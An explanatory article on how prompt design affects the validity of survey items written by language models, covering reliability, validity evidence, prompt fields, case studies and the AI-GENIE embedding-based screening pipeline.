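# Prompt design and the validity of survey measures written by language models

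## Survey scales, and what a language model does when it writes one

A survey scale is a set of questions or statements whose answers researchers combine into one score. The score represents something that nobody can observe directly, such as self-esteem, trust in a government or a person's tendency to be organised. Specialists have traditionally written scales by hand, drafting and testing them repeatedly. Some now do part of this work with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given a short written request, called a prompt, a model can produce dozens of candidate statements. Whether those statements measure what the researcher intended depends partly on the prompt.

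### Constructs, items and scores

Conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, is a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in people's answers. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, add that the construct is also the framework for interpreting the scores, so a vague construct makes their meaning vague.

A construct this broad has distinct parts, or facets. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* (Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino, 2026), which describes an automated pipeline for generating and filtering questionnaire statements, divides conscientiousness into four facets: organised, responsible, disciplined and prudent. Another team might divide it differently. The division matters because nobody is likely to write a question for a facet that isn't on the list.

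An item is a statement or question, such as "I keep my work organized" or "I meet deadlines reliably". A respondent typically rates it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some items are worded in the opposite direction ("I am not concerned with details"), and researchers reverse those ratings before adding them up. The scale is the set of items that go into the total. Developers choose these from a larger item pool, and the usual advice is to write up to five times as many items as the finished scale will have. The need for so many items explains much of the appeal of a machine that writes them cheaply.

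Adding ratings together makes sense only if the items measure something in common. Dimensionality is the number of distinct attributes needed to explain the pattern of answers. If people who keep tidy desks also tend to meet deadlines and think before they act, one attribute may be enough. If tidiness and caution vary independently, the total mixes two attributes, and a tidy but rash person can get the same score as a messy but careful one.

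### Reliability, and how repetition raises it

Reliability is the consistency of the scores. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (Smits, van der Ark and Conijn, 2017) gives the classical definition, in which a person's observed score is a true score plus an error. The true score is the average the person would get over many independent repetitions of the questionnaire. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so a value of 1 would mean no error.

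Nobody can repeat a questionnaire many times on people who neither change nor remember it. Researchers therefore treat each item as a small repetition of the others and look at how strongly the items correlate. The usual coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. It multiplies k/(k − 1), where k is the number of items, by one minus the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score. Put every item on the same footing by giving it a variance of 1. The item variances then sum to k, the variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between items, and the expression simplifies to standardised alpha:

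α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If ten conscientiousness items spread over the four facets correlate at 0.3 on average, alpha is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, which is above the 0.70 that many researchers treat as the minimum. If the developer replaces them with ten versions of "I keep my desk tidy" that correlate at 0.6, alpha rises to 6 / 6.4, or 0.94, even though the new scale measures little besides how tidy people keep their desks.

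Padding a scale with paraphrases has a similar effect. Five varied items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.68. Suppose each item gains a paraphrase that correlates at 0.9 with its original and at 0.3 with everything else. The average correlation rises only to 0.37, but alpha rises to 0.85, even though the added items cover nothing new. Alpha depends only on the number of items and their correlations, so agreement from shared wording raises it as much as agreement from a shared trait.

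*Extending the Technology Acceptance Model*, a study of nursing and midwifery students in Ghana, reports alphas from 0.892 to 0.957 for its scales. It notes that several items within the scales were close paraphrases of one another, and attributes part of the high reliability to this redundancy rather than to breadth.

A developer who keeps picking the items that correlate best with the rest ends up with a scale covering only a narrow part of the construct, a problem psychometricians call the attenuation paradox (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022, *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*). Smits and colleagues showed that selecting for high alpha can exclude items that help predict a diagnosis. They took 242 patients' answers to ten depression items and chose five items twice, once to maximise alpha and once to maximise the correlation between the total and a clinical diagnosis.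 The two sets shared only one item. One of the items chosen for prediction had the weakest correlation with the other nine, so a search for high alpha would drop it early. A low correlation may also mean that the item is bad, and for a narrow construct the developer may want closely correlated items.

Steger and colleagues also warn against reading alpha as proof that a scale has one dimension. For example, a scale could have five items that measure tidiness and five that measure caution, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.32, which gives an alpha of 0.83. A reader who saw only the alpha would have no reason to suspect that the scale measures two attributes.

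These weaknesses matter more when a language model writes the items. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, note that language models asked for many items often drift towards similar phrasing unless the procedure prevents it. Without such a safeguard, a model may well write the repetitive items that inflate alpha. Researchers can catch some of the repetition before anyone answers the items by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each item means.

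### Validity belongs to a use of the scores

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional reference, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, validity is not a fixed property of a scale. A conscientiousness scale might work well for comparing averages in an anonymous survey but badly for choosing among job applicants, who have a strong reason to exaggerate their punctuality. Some theorists object that use is a separate matter and that a scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Sireci and Benítez accept that evidence of this is necessary but argue that it is not enough, because scores affect people through the actions someone takes based on them.

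The *Standards* list five sources of evidence. Evidence on content concerns whether the items represent the construct, and usually comes from experts who rate them. In one study that Sireci and Benítez describe, reading teachers rated how well each of 1,370 items from an adult reading test measured its objective, using a six-point scale. About 73% of the items had a median rating of at least 4, and the rest were sent back for revision or dropped. For conscientiousness, experts would look for missing facets as well as items that measure something else.

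Evidence on response processes concerns what people think as they answer. Interviewers once asked Spanish and Dutch respondents whom they had in mind when they rated the importance of "family". The Spanish word *familia* includes the extended family, while the Dutch *gezin* means only the household, so the ratings were not comparable. The item "I keep my work organized" could pose a similar problem for a retired person, or for someone whose assistant does the filing.

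Evidence on internal structure comes from respondents' answers and covers reliability and dimensionality. Researchers usually study dimensionality with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying attributes that would reproduce the correlations between items. The results can differ from the structure the researchers planned. For example, one team expected several dimensions in a test of "computational thinking" but found support for only one.

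A scale should also relate to other variables as theory predicts. Among 178 students who took two different test batteries, the two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67, while correlations between reading and mathematics were between 0.45 and 0.50. Likewise, scores on a new conscientiousness scale should correlate more strongly with scores on an established conscientiousness scale than with extraversion scores.

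The last source of validity evidence is the consequences of using the scores. If an employer screens applicants by questionnaire, someone has to check whether the practice disproportionately excludes a particular group. United States guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact.

Not every scale needs all five kinds of evidence, but one kind alone is seldom enough to support a claim of validity. This matters when researchers say they have "validated" items written by a model. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues state explicitly that by validation they mean internal structure only, and that their pipeline does not address how scores relate to other measures.

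### How a model produces an item

A language model generates text one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If w₁ to wₙ are the successive words of an item, its probability is a product:

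P(item | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so it can affect every word of an item. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a prompt asks only for items on conscientiousness, and that after the words "I always" the model gives "finish" a probability of 0.20 and "check" a probability of 0.05. A second prompt adds that conscientiousness includes prudence, which raises the probability of "check" to 0.15. Out of sixty items that begin this way, about nine will then continue with "check" instead of about three. The longer prompt changes what the pool is likely to contain, but does not determine the wording of any one item. A setting called temperature also controls how likely improbable words are to come up.

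The software draws words at random, so the same prompt can yield different items each time. A researcher who generates one scale from each of two prompts and finds a difference therefore cannot be sure that the prompts caused it.

Nothing in the procedure checks an item against a theory of conscientiousness. Hommel, Wollang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transformer-Based Deep Neural Language Modeling for Construct-Specific Automatic Item Generation* that the aim is a sentence conditioned on a construct, but the model conditions only on words. They therefore used a few words to stand in for the construct. They took GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on 1,715 published personality items, each preceded by labels such as "anxiety" or "neuroticism". After this training, the model could complete the pattern with a new item when given only a label.

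For conscientiousness, the items given to respondents included "I am not always on time for work", "I work too hard" and "I do not like to read or study", all approved by two expert judges. Among 220 respondents, the five items written by GPT-2 had an internal consistency of 0.46 (on omega, a relative of alpha), compared with 0.81 for five established human-written items. The low value makes sense, because a person can dislike studying and still never be late. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so this result is weak evidence about how a current model would perform, but it shows that items generated from a label alone can each look reasonable and still be only loosely related.

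The other influence on the output is the model's training text, which contains published scales. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. They hid the most informative word of each item and asked the model to supply it. The average success rate was 39%, and GPT-5's was 79%. When asked which attribute an item measured, the models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1.

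Some of this is good guessing rather than memory, and Han and colleagues concede that they had no uncontaminated model for comparison. When they gave models only the questionnaire's name and an item number, the average model's reconstruction was no closer in meaning to the real item than a short definition of the trait. GPT-5 came much closer. The strongest models seem to have learned the famous questionnaires well, and weaker ones seem to have learned roughly what such questionnaires are about.

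Han and colleagues studied models as test-takers, but their finding also applies to models that write tests. A request for conscientiousness items steers the model towards text that contains many existing ones. Hommel and colleagues found that 164 of 1,360 generated items (12%) nearly matched an item in the training set. For example, their model wrote "I like to be the center of attention" when the training set contained "I love to be the center of attention". The model had just been trained on those items, so the rate for an ordinary chatbot could be quite different.

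However, copying does not explain everything the model could do. It also wrote items for five constructs whose labels were absent from the extra training, and three of those scales (benevolence, egalitarianism and pessimism) had an internal consistency above 0.70. But nearly everyone agreed with egalitarianism items such as "I believe that all races are created equal", so those items do little to tell people apart.

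### From item templates to chat models

Automatic item generation is older than language models. In its classical form, an expert writes a template with gaps, and a program fills them with every permitted combination of words or numbers. Attali, Runge and colleagues (2022), in *The interactive reading task*, observe that this suits material that is easy to model, such as mathematics problems, and needs a highly skilled content expert for each template. Templates are harder to use for personality items. Hommel and colleagues give the example of "I am the life of the party", a standard extraversion item in which no single word describes extraverted behaviour and hardly any noun could replace "party". Von Davier avoided templates by training a neural network on established personality statements. It produced grammatical new ones, but users could not specify which trait they should measure. Hommel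 and colleagues added that control with their labels. Hernandez and Nie (2023) and Götz and colleagues (2024) later generated entire item pools, the latter with GPT-2 for the Big Five and for a new construct, "wanderlust". Four psychologists had to read thousands of Götz and colleagues' items to select fewer than a hundred. General chat models then removed the need for special training. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues prompted models such as GPT-4o and collected nearly half a million items in one simulation study. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, some researchers now use an existing test item as a kind of template, pasting it into the prompt and asking for others built the same way.

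### The claim about expert prompts

With a general chat model, researchers apply their knowledge mainly through the prompt before the items exist. Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, end a study of body awareness questionnaires by pointing to "the role of appropriate prompt design by experts in social research". Stated as a testable claim, this means that prompt design by such experts helps to control the validity of what the model writes. The claim contains three assertions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

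The prompt almost certainly changes the content of the items, given how models generate text. We don't yet know whether a fuller prompt makes the items cover conscientiousness more completely and overlap less with neighbouring traits such as perfectionism. Researchers can test this without recruiting respondents, by comparing pools of items from different prompts.

Another is that the prompt changes the scale's statistical properties, including its reliability, its dimensionality, and how well it separates people at different levels of the trait. A change in content does not necessarily change these properties, because item pools with different wording may behave alike, and items that look interchangeable may behave differently. Testing for a change requires answers from people, and alpha alone is not enough, as the arithmetic above shows.

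The remaining claim is that expertise makes the prompt better. A proper test would compare prompts written by experts with prompts written by non-experts, using the same model and the same checks afterwards. A detailed prompt outperforming a vague one is weaker evidence, since non-experts can also write long, detailed prompts.

There is a good argument that experts should write better prompts. Angelelli and colleagues point out that a model may slip an unintended construct into a questionnaire, and that this is harder to spot than nonsense. Someone who knows the literature on conscientiousness can name its facets and rule out neighbouring constructs in advance. But Han and colleagues found that models already match items to traits almost perfectly on famous questionnaires. For a trait as well documented as conscientiousness, a beginner's one-line prompt may therefore draw out much of what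 an expert would have specified. If so, expertise should matter most when the construct is new, disputed or specific to one population.

"Experts in social research" could mean people who are skilled at wording questions or people who know what conscientiousness consists of, and the difference matters for the claim. *What Can Prompt Engineering Learn From Questionnaire Design?* (Huang, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from the survey organisation NORC, argues that survey researchers already know how to word a request to get a clearer and fuller answer. It takes a standard checklist of faults in survey questions, such as conflicting instructions and undefined terms, and offers a counterpart in prompting for eight of the nine headings. The presentation does not test this analogy, and it lists the analogy's limits. A model does not tire of a long questionnaire or try to look good in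 front of an interviewer. Survey researchers also try not to steer the answer, whereas anyone who prompts a model for items steers it on purpose.

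## Specifying the construct in the prompt

A request for survey items can be a single sentence or a full page. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, prints two long prompts that together produced 32,000 Big Five items. One follows AI-GENIE and gives the model the names of a trait and its four facets, the audience and the response options. The other supplies definitions, typical behaviours, forbidden words and wording rules. A researcher fills in such a prompt field by field, and each field is meant to prevent a particular kind of bad item.

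The arguments for using these fields are stronger than the evidence that they work. Brooks's two prompts differ in several fields, so the results cannot show which field mattered. Other teams often publish only one prompt, with no alternative to compare it with.

### The fields and their purposes

A definition specifies which sense of a word the model should use. "Prudent" can mean thrifty, cautious or sensible, and a prompt that contains only the label may produce items on all three. Brooks defines it as "careful consideration of consequences before acting" and adds examples of prudent behaviour, such as checking details before deciding. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, took their definitions from the publications or websites behind each theory. There is some sign that definitions help. With Brooks's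 fuller prompt, items for one facet were more clearly distinct from items for the others, but the gain was small and may not have come from the definitions.

Listing the facets in the prompt makes the model less likely to miss one. Suppose, hypothetically, that without such a list, one in twenty of a model's conscientiousness items is about prudence. If the items were independent, a set of twenty would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing nothing on prudence. A quota ensures that each facet has items labeled with it. Brooks asked for two items per facet at a time and repeated the request until each facet had twenty. However, the model supplies the labels along with the items, and the labels can be wrong. One item labeled "disciplined" described thinking before acting, and all five embedding models that Brooks used placed it closer to "prudent".

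Some researchers let the model choose the facets. *Is AI Smart Enough to Identify the Right Factors?* describes a pilot study in which ChatGPT-4 wrote items on attitudes to censorship, and the researchers compared the structure it suggested with the answers of 227 students. Facets taken from a model need this kind of check because themes that look distinct in a text may not correspond to differences between people.

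Drift into a neighbouring construct is harder to prevent. Brooks wrote down what each trait is not. Conscientiousness, for instance, is not workaholism or social conformity, and a person may seem organised only because an administrative job demands it. But neither prompt included these boundaries, so the study cannot show whether they would have helped. They could even backfire, because forbidding items about workaholism also adds the word "workaholism" to the text that the model continues from. Stating a contrast ("whether the person finishes tasks, not how many hours they work") may be safer than only naming a forbidden topic.

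An item can fit the construct but not the people who answer it. For conscientiousness, Lim and colleagues' models wrote "I consistently meet deadlines for my assignments", where the established questionnaire has "I am always prepared". The generated items tended to be more concrete in this way. Concreteness can be useful, but this item suits a student better than a pensioner, and the prompt had no field for the population.

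The setting matters for similar reasons. *UX Remix* (2025) contains a prompt for adapting existing constructs to evaluate a new product, with slots for a description of the system, the purpose of the evaluation and the researcher's hypothesis. Including the hypothesis seems unwise, since the model's wording may then be biased towards confirming it. Huang and colleagues suggest writing the prompt in a language other than English for respondents from other cultures. They warn that models often rely on stereotypes when they do tailor text to a culture.

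The prompt also has to specify whether respondents will describe themselves ("I keep my promises") or someone else ("The patient keeps appointments"). An item pool that mixes the two can't be used without rewriting. Lim and colleagues specified the grammatical subject of every item, matching the questionnaire they were extending. They also requested items that indicate a high level of the trait separately from items that indicate a low level.

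The prompt should include the response format so that the model writes items that fit it. For example, "How often do you plan ahead?" does not work with options that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The AI-GENIE prompt lists the five options and notes that the researcher will add them later, so that the model does not write them into the items.

Wording rules address faults listed in survey textbooks. The best known is the double-barrelled item, which asks about two things at once, so a respondent who agrees with only one of them cannot answer accurately. Brooks's fuller prompt limits each item to one behaviour, belief, preference, feeling or tendency, and discourages words such as "always" and "never". Because the model might not follow its instructions, Brooks also used a program that rejected items outside a range of 4 to 24 words and flagged any that looked double-barrelled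 for a person to judge later. Software can easily check length, but recognising a double-barrelled item requires some understanding of what it asks.

Some instructions are too vague to exclude any particular kind of item. In the AI-GENIE prompt, items must be "novel, UNIQUE, reliable, and valid", but a model has no respondents' answers from which to judge reliability or validity.

Banned terms prevent items that merely repeat the name of the construct ("I am a conscientious person") and keep out technical vocabulary. Lim and colleagues banned the trait's name. Brooks's fuller prompt bans the names of the trait and its facets, along with obvious derivatives, and a program enforces the ban, which makes this the most dependable field. However, the ban would also exclude good items such as "I keep my work organized", because "organized" is an everyday word as well as the name of a facet.

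Example items show the model the form, length and tone that the researcher wants, and Huang and colleagues recommend giving several. The model may copy the examples' content as well as their form, so both of Brooks's prompts include a list of items to avoid, which contains the items the model has already written in the same run. This list discourages repeats but doesn't prevent the model from copying a published scale. An expert could add items from existing scales to the list, but the prompt would then give the model their exact wording, so it is safer to compare the output with published items afterwards.

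With so many fields, their order may matter too. Huang and colleagues advise putting the request at the end when a prompt has a long preamble.

### An example: trust in local government

The prompts and items in this example are the author's own illustrations, and no model produced them. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how far residents trust their local government. A one-line prompt would be:

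> Write twelve survey items that measure trust in local government.

A model could reasonably answer with items on honesty, on satisfaction with services, or on whether residents have any influence. All of these appear near the word "trust" in writing about local politics. A defined prompt narrows the request:

> Trust in local government is a resident's expectation that the council will act capably, honestly and in residents' interests, even when nobody is checking. Write four items each on capability, honesty and concern for residents. Ask what the resident expects of the council, not how satisfied they are with services, which party they support, how they see national government or how much influence they have.

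The definition and the quotas now settle what the items should cover. They don't settle which council the items are about. In parts of England two councils serve the same address: the district council collects household waste, and the county council maintains the roads. Someone who studies local government will know this, and will also know that many residents have never contacted either council. A full prompt adds that knowledge, together with the format and the rules of wording:

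> The respondents are adults living in the district, including people who have never contacted the council. Ask only about the district council, which collects household waste and decides planning applications. The county council maintains the roads. Respondents will choose from five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each item should state the respondent's own view, express one idea in at most fifteen words, and use everyday language. Do not use the words "trust", "integrity", "competent" or "procurement". Follow the form of these examples but not their content: "The district council admits its mistakes." "The district council wastes money."

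The table lists items that a shorter prompt would permit and the field that rules each one out.

| Item | What is wrong with it | Field that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| "I am satisfied with my local services." | Measures satisfaction | Neighbouring constructs |
| "People like me have a say in local decisions." | Measures the resident's influence | Neighbouring constructs |
| A twelfth item on honesty, and none on capability | Leaves out part of the construct | Facets, with a quota for each |
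| "The council can be relied on to mend potholes." | Concerns the county council | Setting |
| "The council dealt fairly with my last complaint." | Assumes that the respondent has complained | Population |
| "Most residents think the council is honest." | Asks about other people's views | Perspective |
| "How often does the council keep its word?" | Does not fit the response options | Response format |
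| "Local officials are honest and hard-working." | Asks two things at once | Rules of wording |
| "The council shows integrity in procurement." | Uses jargon | Banned terms |

All of these rules would allow both "The district council hides bad news from residents" and "The district council would look after my street even if nobody complained."

The defined prompt excludes questions about parties, but supporters of the ruling party may still agree with every favourable statement about the council, and only respondents' answers would reveal this. Banning the word "trust" also removes the plainest item, "I trust the district council", which some researchers would want to keep. The division into capability, honesty and concern is a theory, and residents may not make these distinctions or may care more about something the theory leaves out.

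### Specifications in practice

In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how engaged patients are in psychotherapy. They referred ChatGPT-4o to a published theory, Holdsworth and colleagues' Model of Client Engagement, instead of giving it a definition, and relied on what the model had learned about the theory in training. The theory covers the causes of engagement, such as motivation and the relationship with the therapist, the effort patients make within and between sessions, and the results of treatment. The team also supplied a sample item, "Please rate how motivated the patient is to engage in therapy", with a scale from 0 to 100. They worded it for an observer because the rater would see only a transcript of the session. To widen coverage, they had the model list synonyms and related terms, turned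 these into further prompts, and ended up with 120 items.

Naming a theory in the prompt is easier than explaining it, but if the prompt only names the theory, the researcher cannot tell which version the model is using. Huang and colleagues recommend giving a model the exact documents it should work from. That advice seems right here, particularly for a theory less well known than the Big Five.

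The sample item visibly influenced the form of the finished scale. All eight items begin "Please rate how" and end with a labelled scale from 0 to 100. The finished scale kept less of the theory's breadth. An automated procedure first kept items that correlated strongly with the rest, then chose the eight that correlated best with other measures of motivation, effort, symptoms and the relationship with the therapist. Most of the eight concern work between sessions, three of them mention homework, and none asks about the relationship with the therapist. Alpha was 0.95, which is unsurprising for such similar items.

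The narrow scale still carried useful information, since its scores correlated at 0.41 with patients' own reports of motivation and at 0.38 with their ratings of the relationship. But the study is weak evidence about prompts, because Eberhardt and colleagues tested no alternative prompt, and a small language model, not a person, answered the items by reading 1,131 transcripts. It does show that item selection can narrow a scale even when the prompt defines the construct broadly.

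Experts had a larger part in developing the Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale, which measures what software professionals think of the systems they work with. Kuutila, Ralph and colleagues (2025), in *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)*, divided these systems into technical infrastructure, which one person can use alone, and sociotechnical infrastructure, such as code review and team meetings, which needs several people. Eight domain experts received preliminary definitions and wrote 128 items. ChatGPT-4o then generated 100 more. The team used several prompting techniques and, for those that required examples, drew the examples at random from the experts' items.

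Two of the researchers cut the 228 items to 82, keeping the most concise and general one from each group of similar items. Twenty-three experts then rated how favourable each remaining item was towards the infrastructure, and the team kept twenty. After 225 software professionals answered these, statistical selection reduced them to eleven. Six of the eleven came from the model, which is 6% of its original items, compared with 4% of the experts' items, but with so few items left the difference means little.

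Kuutila and colleagues showed that some model-written items can pass the same expert ratings and statistical tests as items from experts. They did not show that expert examples make good prompts, because they report no comparison of the prompting techniques, and items written without examples might have done equally well. They also describe the effect of using a language model as unknown.

The finished scale also has two faults that a prompt can forbid. All five sociotechnical items, four of which the model wrote, contain the word "sociotechnical". The team concede that the division is not self-evident to practitioners, so anyone using the scale has to show respondents the definitions. Banning the term might have produced something closer to "Our team's tools make it easy to share information" (the author's own wording). Another item, that the infrastructure "encourages learning and improvement",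 arguably combines two questions.

An earlier project treated the choice of examples as the main problem. In *The creative psychometric item generator*, Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues (2024) built a system that wrote scenarios for a test of creativity, using models that are now long out of date. A test taker reads about an everyday difficulty, such as trouble with a colleague, and proposes a solution. The prompt contained guidelines and scenarios by experts, along with a list of three names, a place and an action that the new scenario had to include. Each prompt used a different list.

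Instructions alone did not keep out bad items. Some scenarios still steered the reader towards particular solutions, so the team used a program to discard any that contained phrases such as "on the one hand" or "must decide". The program also discarded scenarios that were very hard to read.

Language models then answered the scenarios, another model scored the answers for originality, and the four highest-scoring scenarios became the examples for the next round. In preliminary trials, the chosen examples grew increasingly similar, sometimes drastically. Laverghetta and colleagues therefore tried choosing examples that scored high but differed from one another. After five rounds, this method left far fewer near-identical scenarios than choosing by score alone. Choosing examples at random from the output gave the least original answers and the most similar scenarios.

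Human raters judged more of the final scenarios than of the first ones to be suitably complex, but the difficulty ratings hardly changed. The team did not give the scenarios to human test takers and advises against using them without further review. The finding about examples is still useful because researchers do much the same thing by hand when they feed a few favourite items back into a prompt.

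### The costs of specifying more

Example items narrow the generated pool most when they resemble one another. Kuutila and colleagues drew their examples at random from items written by eight experts, which at least avoided showing the model one person's favourites. In the trust case, it would be sensible to include one item from each facet and to change the items between requests.

Other fields in the prompt can also narrow the content. The full prompt mentions household waste and planning applications to identify the district council, and a model could easily respond with four items about waste collection. The phrase "even when nobody is checking" could appear in half the pool. Brooks found on a large scale that items stayed close to whatever the prompt supplied, whether names of traits and facets or descriptions of behaviour.

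Researchers often use embeddings to measure how close items are to the definition used to generate them. Echoes also make this check less informative, because close paraphrases of the definition will score very well. Brooks measured closeness to the same definitions and descriptions that had gone into the fuller prompt, and therefore treats the match as a sign that the prompt had changed the items, not as independent confirmation of their quality. A fairer check would compare the items with a description of the construct by someone who had not seen the prompt. Even a careful comparison of wording has limits, since Angelelli and colleagues found that body awareness items with similar wording could differ in dimensionality.

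The most serious drawback of a detailed prompt is that it builds in the expert's theory. If the theory is wrong, the items will be wrong in the same way, and their consistency may make them look more convincing. Kuutila and colleagues planned for two dimensions, but the first analysis of their twenty items suggested three. They removed poorly fitting items until two dimensions remained, and the other half of the sample supported the result. The third dimension may have been just a side effect of negative wording, since all but one of the reverse-worded items dropped out. But a team that expected three dimensions might instead have written more items for the third.

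An expert's opinions can enter the prompt in the same way. An expert who thinks people distrust councils because they misunderstand them might define trust so that any criticism of the council counts as a lack of it. The model is unlikely to flag the problem, and the prompt will look thorough.

A one-line prompt can help expose such choices. *Partnering with AI for instrument development* (Beghetto, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents ChatGPT 4 as a partner in developing and refining instruments, and a researcher could also use a model to question the specification. Running the one-line prompt alongside the full one takes minutes. The researcher then looks for themes that only the one-line prompt produced and decides whether they meant to exclude each one. In the trust example, the researcher deliberately excluded residents' influence over decisions. But if the one-line prompt also produced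 "The council treats every neighbourhood equally", the researcher might realise that they had forgotten fairness between neighbourhoods.

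## Checking generated items before people answer them

Running two prompts a few dozen times can produce more items than people are willing to answer. Software can screen them first, using either the text of the items alone or answers a language model gives in place of people. Researchers often use the same checks to compare prompts. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino, for example, judge prompting techniques by analysing the text of the items, without human respondents. How much to trust such a comparison depends on what the analysis can detect.

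### From sentences to clusters

Their analysis uses AI-GENIE, the pipeline that Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues developed. It reduces a large pool of items to a smaller one and scores how well the items fall into the intended facets.

The pipeline first uses a small OpenAI model to turn each item into an embedding, which here is a list of 1,536 numbers. It then treats these numbers as if they were survey answers. Each item has a column, as in a survey table, but each row is a position in the embedding instead of a respondent. Two items correlate if their numbers tend to be high in the same rows and low in the same rows.

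Psychometricians designed the later steps for people's answers, but the pipeline applies them to text embeddings. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues respond that the calculations need only a table of continuous variables with meaningful correlations, and that the rows don't have to be persons. This is true of the arithmetic, but the 1,536 positions in an embedding are not a sample of any population, so words like "dimension" and "stability" mean something different when applied to text.

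The pipeline uses the correlations to build a network in which each item is a node. Linking every pair would clutter the network, so the pipeline keeps only some of the links. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues tried two methods of choosing them. TMFG adds items one at a time, favouring the strongest correlations while keeping the number of links low. EBICglasso keeps a link only if two items are still related after accounting for all the other items.

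An algorithm called Walktrap then looks for clusters by simulating random walks along the links. A walk that starts among tightly connected items tends to stay there, which reveals the group. Exploratory graph analysis consists of building the network and finding its clusters. Principal component analysis, the more common method, does badly on embeddings. In simulations by Garrido and colleagues, which Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues cite, it overestimated the number of dimensions by about 15 on average and was never correct. Exploratory graph analysis found the right number 95.6% of the time, after redundant and unstable items were removed.

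Conscientiousness items should cluster by the trait's four facets, but they often don't. For example, the item "I double-check my work before submitting it", written for the "disciplined" facet, may cluster with the "responsible" items instead.

### Removing near-duplicates

"I enjoy social events with lots of people" and "I thrive in large gatherings" are nearly the same item, though the only word they share is "I". A search for matching words would miss the pair. AI-GENIE catches it because two items with the same meaning have links to the same other items in the network. The measure of this is weighted topological overlap, which geneticists use to find genes that work together. *Gene connectivity, function, and sequence conservation*, a study of yeast, gives the formula for links with weights between 0 and 1:

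ωᵢⱼ = (Σᵤ aᵢᵤ·aᵤⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − aᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between items i and j, the sum runs over all the other items u, and kᵢ is the total weight of item i's links. The sum is large when both items have strong links to the same neighbours.

In an invented example, "I keep my work organized" and "My work is always in order" have a link of 0.30. Both also link to the same three items, the first with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and the second with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the paired weights and adding the products gives 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.15. The second item has the smaller total weight, 0.90, so the overlap is (0.15 + 0.30) / (0.90 + 1 − 0.30), or 0.28. Two other items have a link of 0.10, a total weight of 1.0 each, and one shared neighbour, to which they link at 0.3 and 0.2. Their overlap is 0.16 / 1.90, or 0.08.

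AI-GENIE treats a pair of items as redundant if their overlap exceeds 0.20. From each redundant pair or group, it keeps the item that overlaps least with the rest of the pool. It then recalculates everything and repeats until no redundant pairs remain. This rule favours the most unusual wording of an idea, which is not always the clearest.

The usual cut-off for people's answers is 0.25, but Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues lowered it to 0.20 because almost identical sentences were getting through. They say they chose 0.20 largely by trial and error. A lower cut-off produces a shorter scale, so anyone comparing two prompts has to fix the value in advance and use it for both.

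### Removing items that change cluster

Some of the remaining items sit between clusters. To find them, the pipeline draws 100 artificial data sets from a multivariate normal distribution based on the original embeddings, then looks for clusters again in each one (Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues, 2026, *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*). The pipeline discards an item as unstable if it lands in its usual cluster in fewer than 75 of the 100 data sets. For example, "I make myself known at parties" belonged to the "assertive" facet of extraversion but was sometimes grouped with the "friendly" items. The pipeline repeats this step too, usually two or three times.

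Resampling survey answers shows how much a result depends on who took part, but resampling embeddings shows only whether an item keeps its position when its embedding changes slightly. A stable item could still behave quite differently from what its embedding suggests when any group of people answers it.

The step also disfavours items that legitimately belong to two facets. "I plan my week so that I don't let anyone down" is about being both organised and responsible, and some researchers would want it for that reason. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues acknowledge that items with more than one dimension often cause instability, but say the procedure can cope with complex constructs.

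### Scoring the match with the intended facets

At the beginning and the end, AI-GENIE compares the clusters it has found with the facets for which the model wrote the items. The score is normalised mutual information, or NMI. It builds on entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the group of an item picked at random. If X is the intended grouping and P(x) is the share of items in group x, then:

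H(X) = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

The clusters found, Y, have an entropy H(Y) of the same form, and the two groupings together have a joint entropy H(X, Y). Mutual information is the overlap between them, or, as *Analysis of Network Clustering Algorithms and Cluster Quality Metrics at Scale* puts it, how much we learn about one grouping from knowing the other. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives a score between 0 and 1:

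I(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

NMI = 2 · I(X, Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

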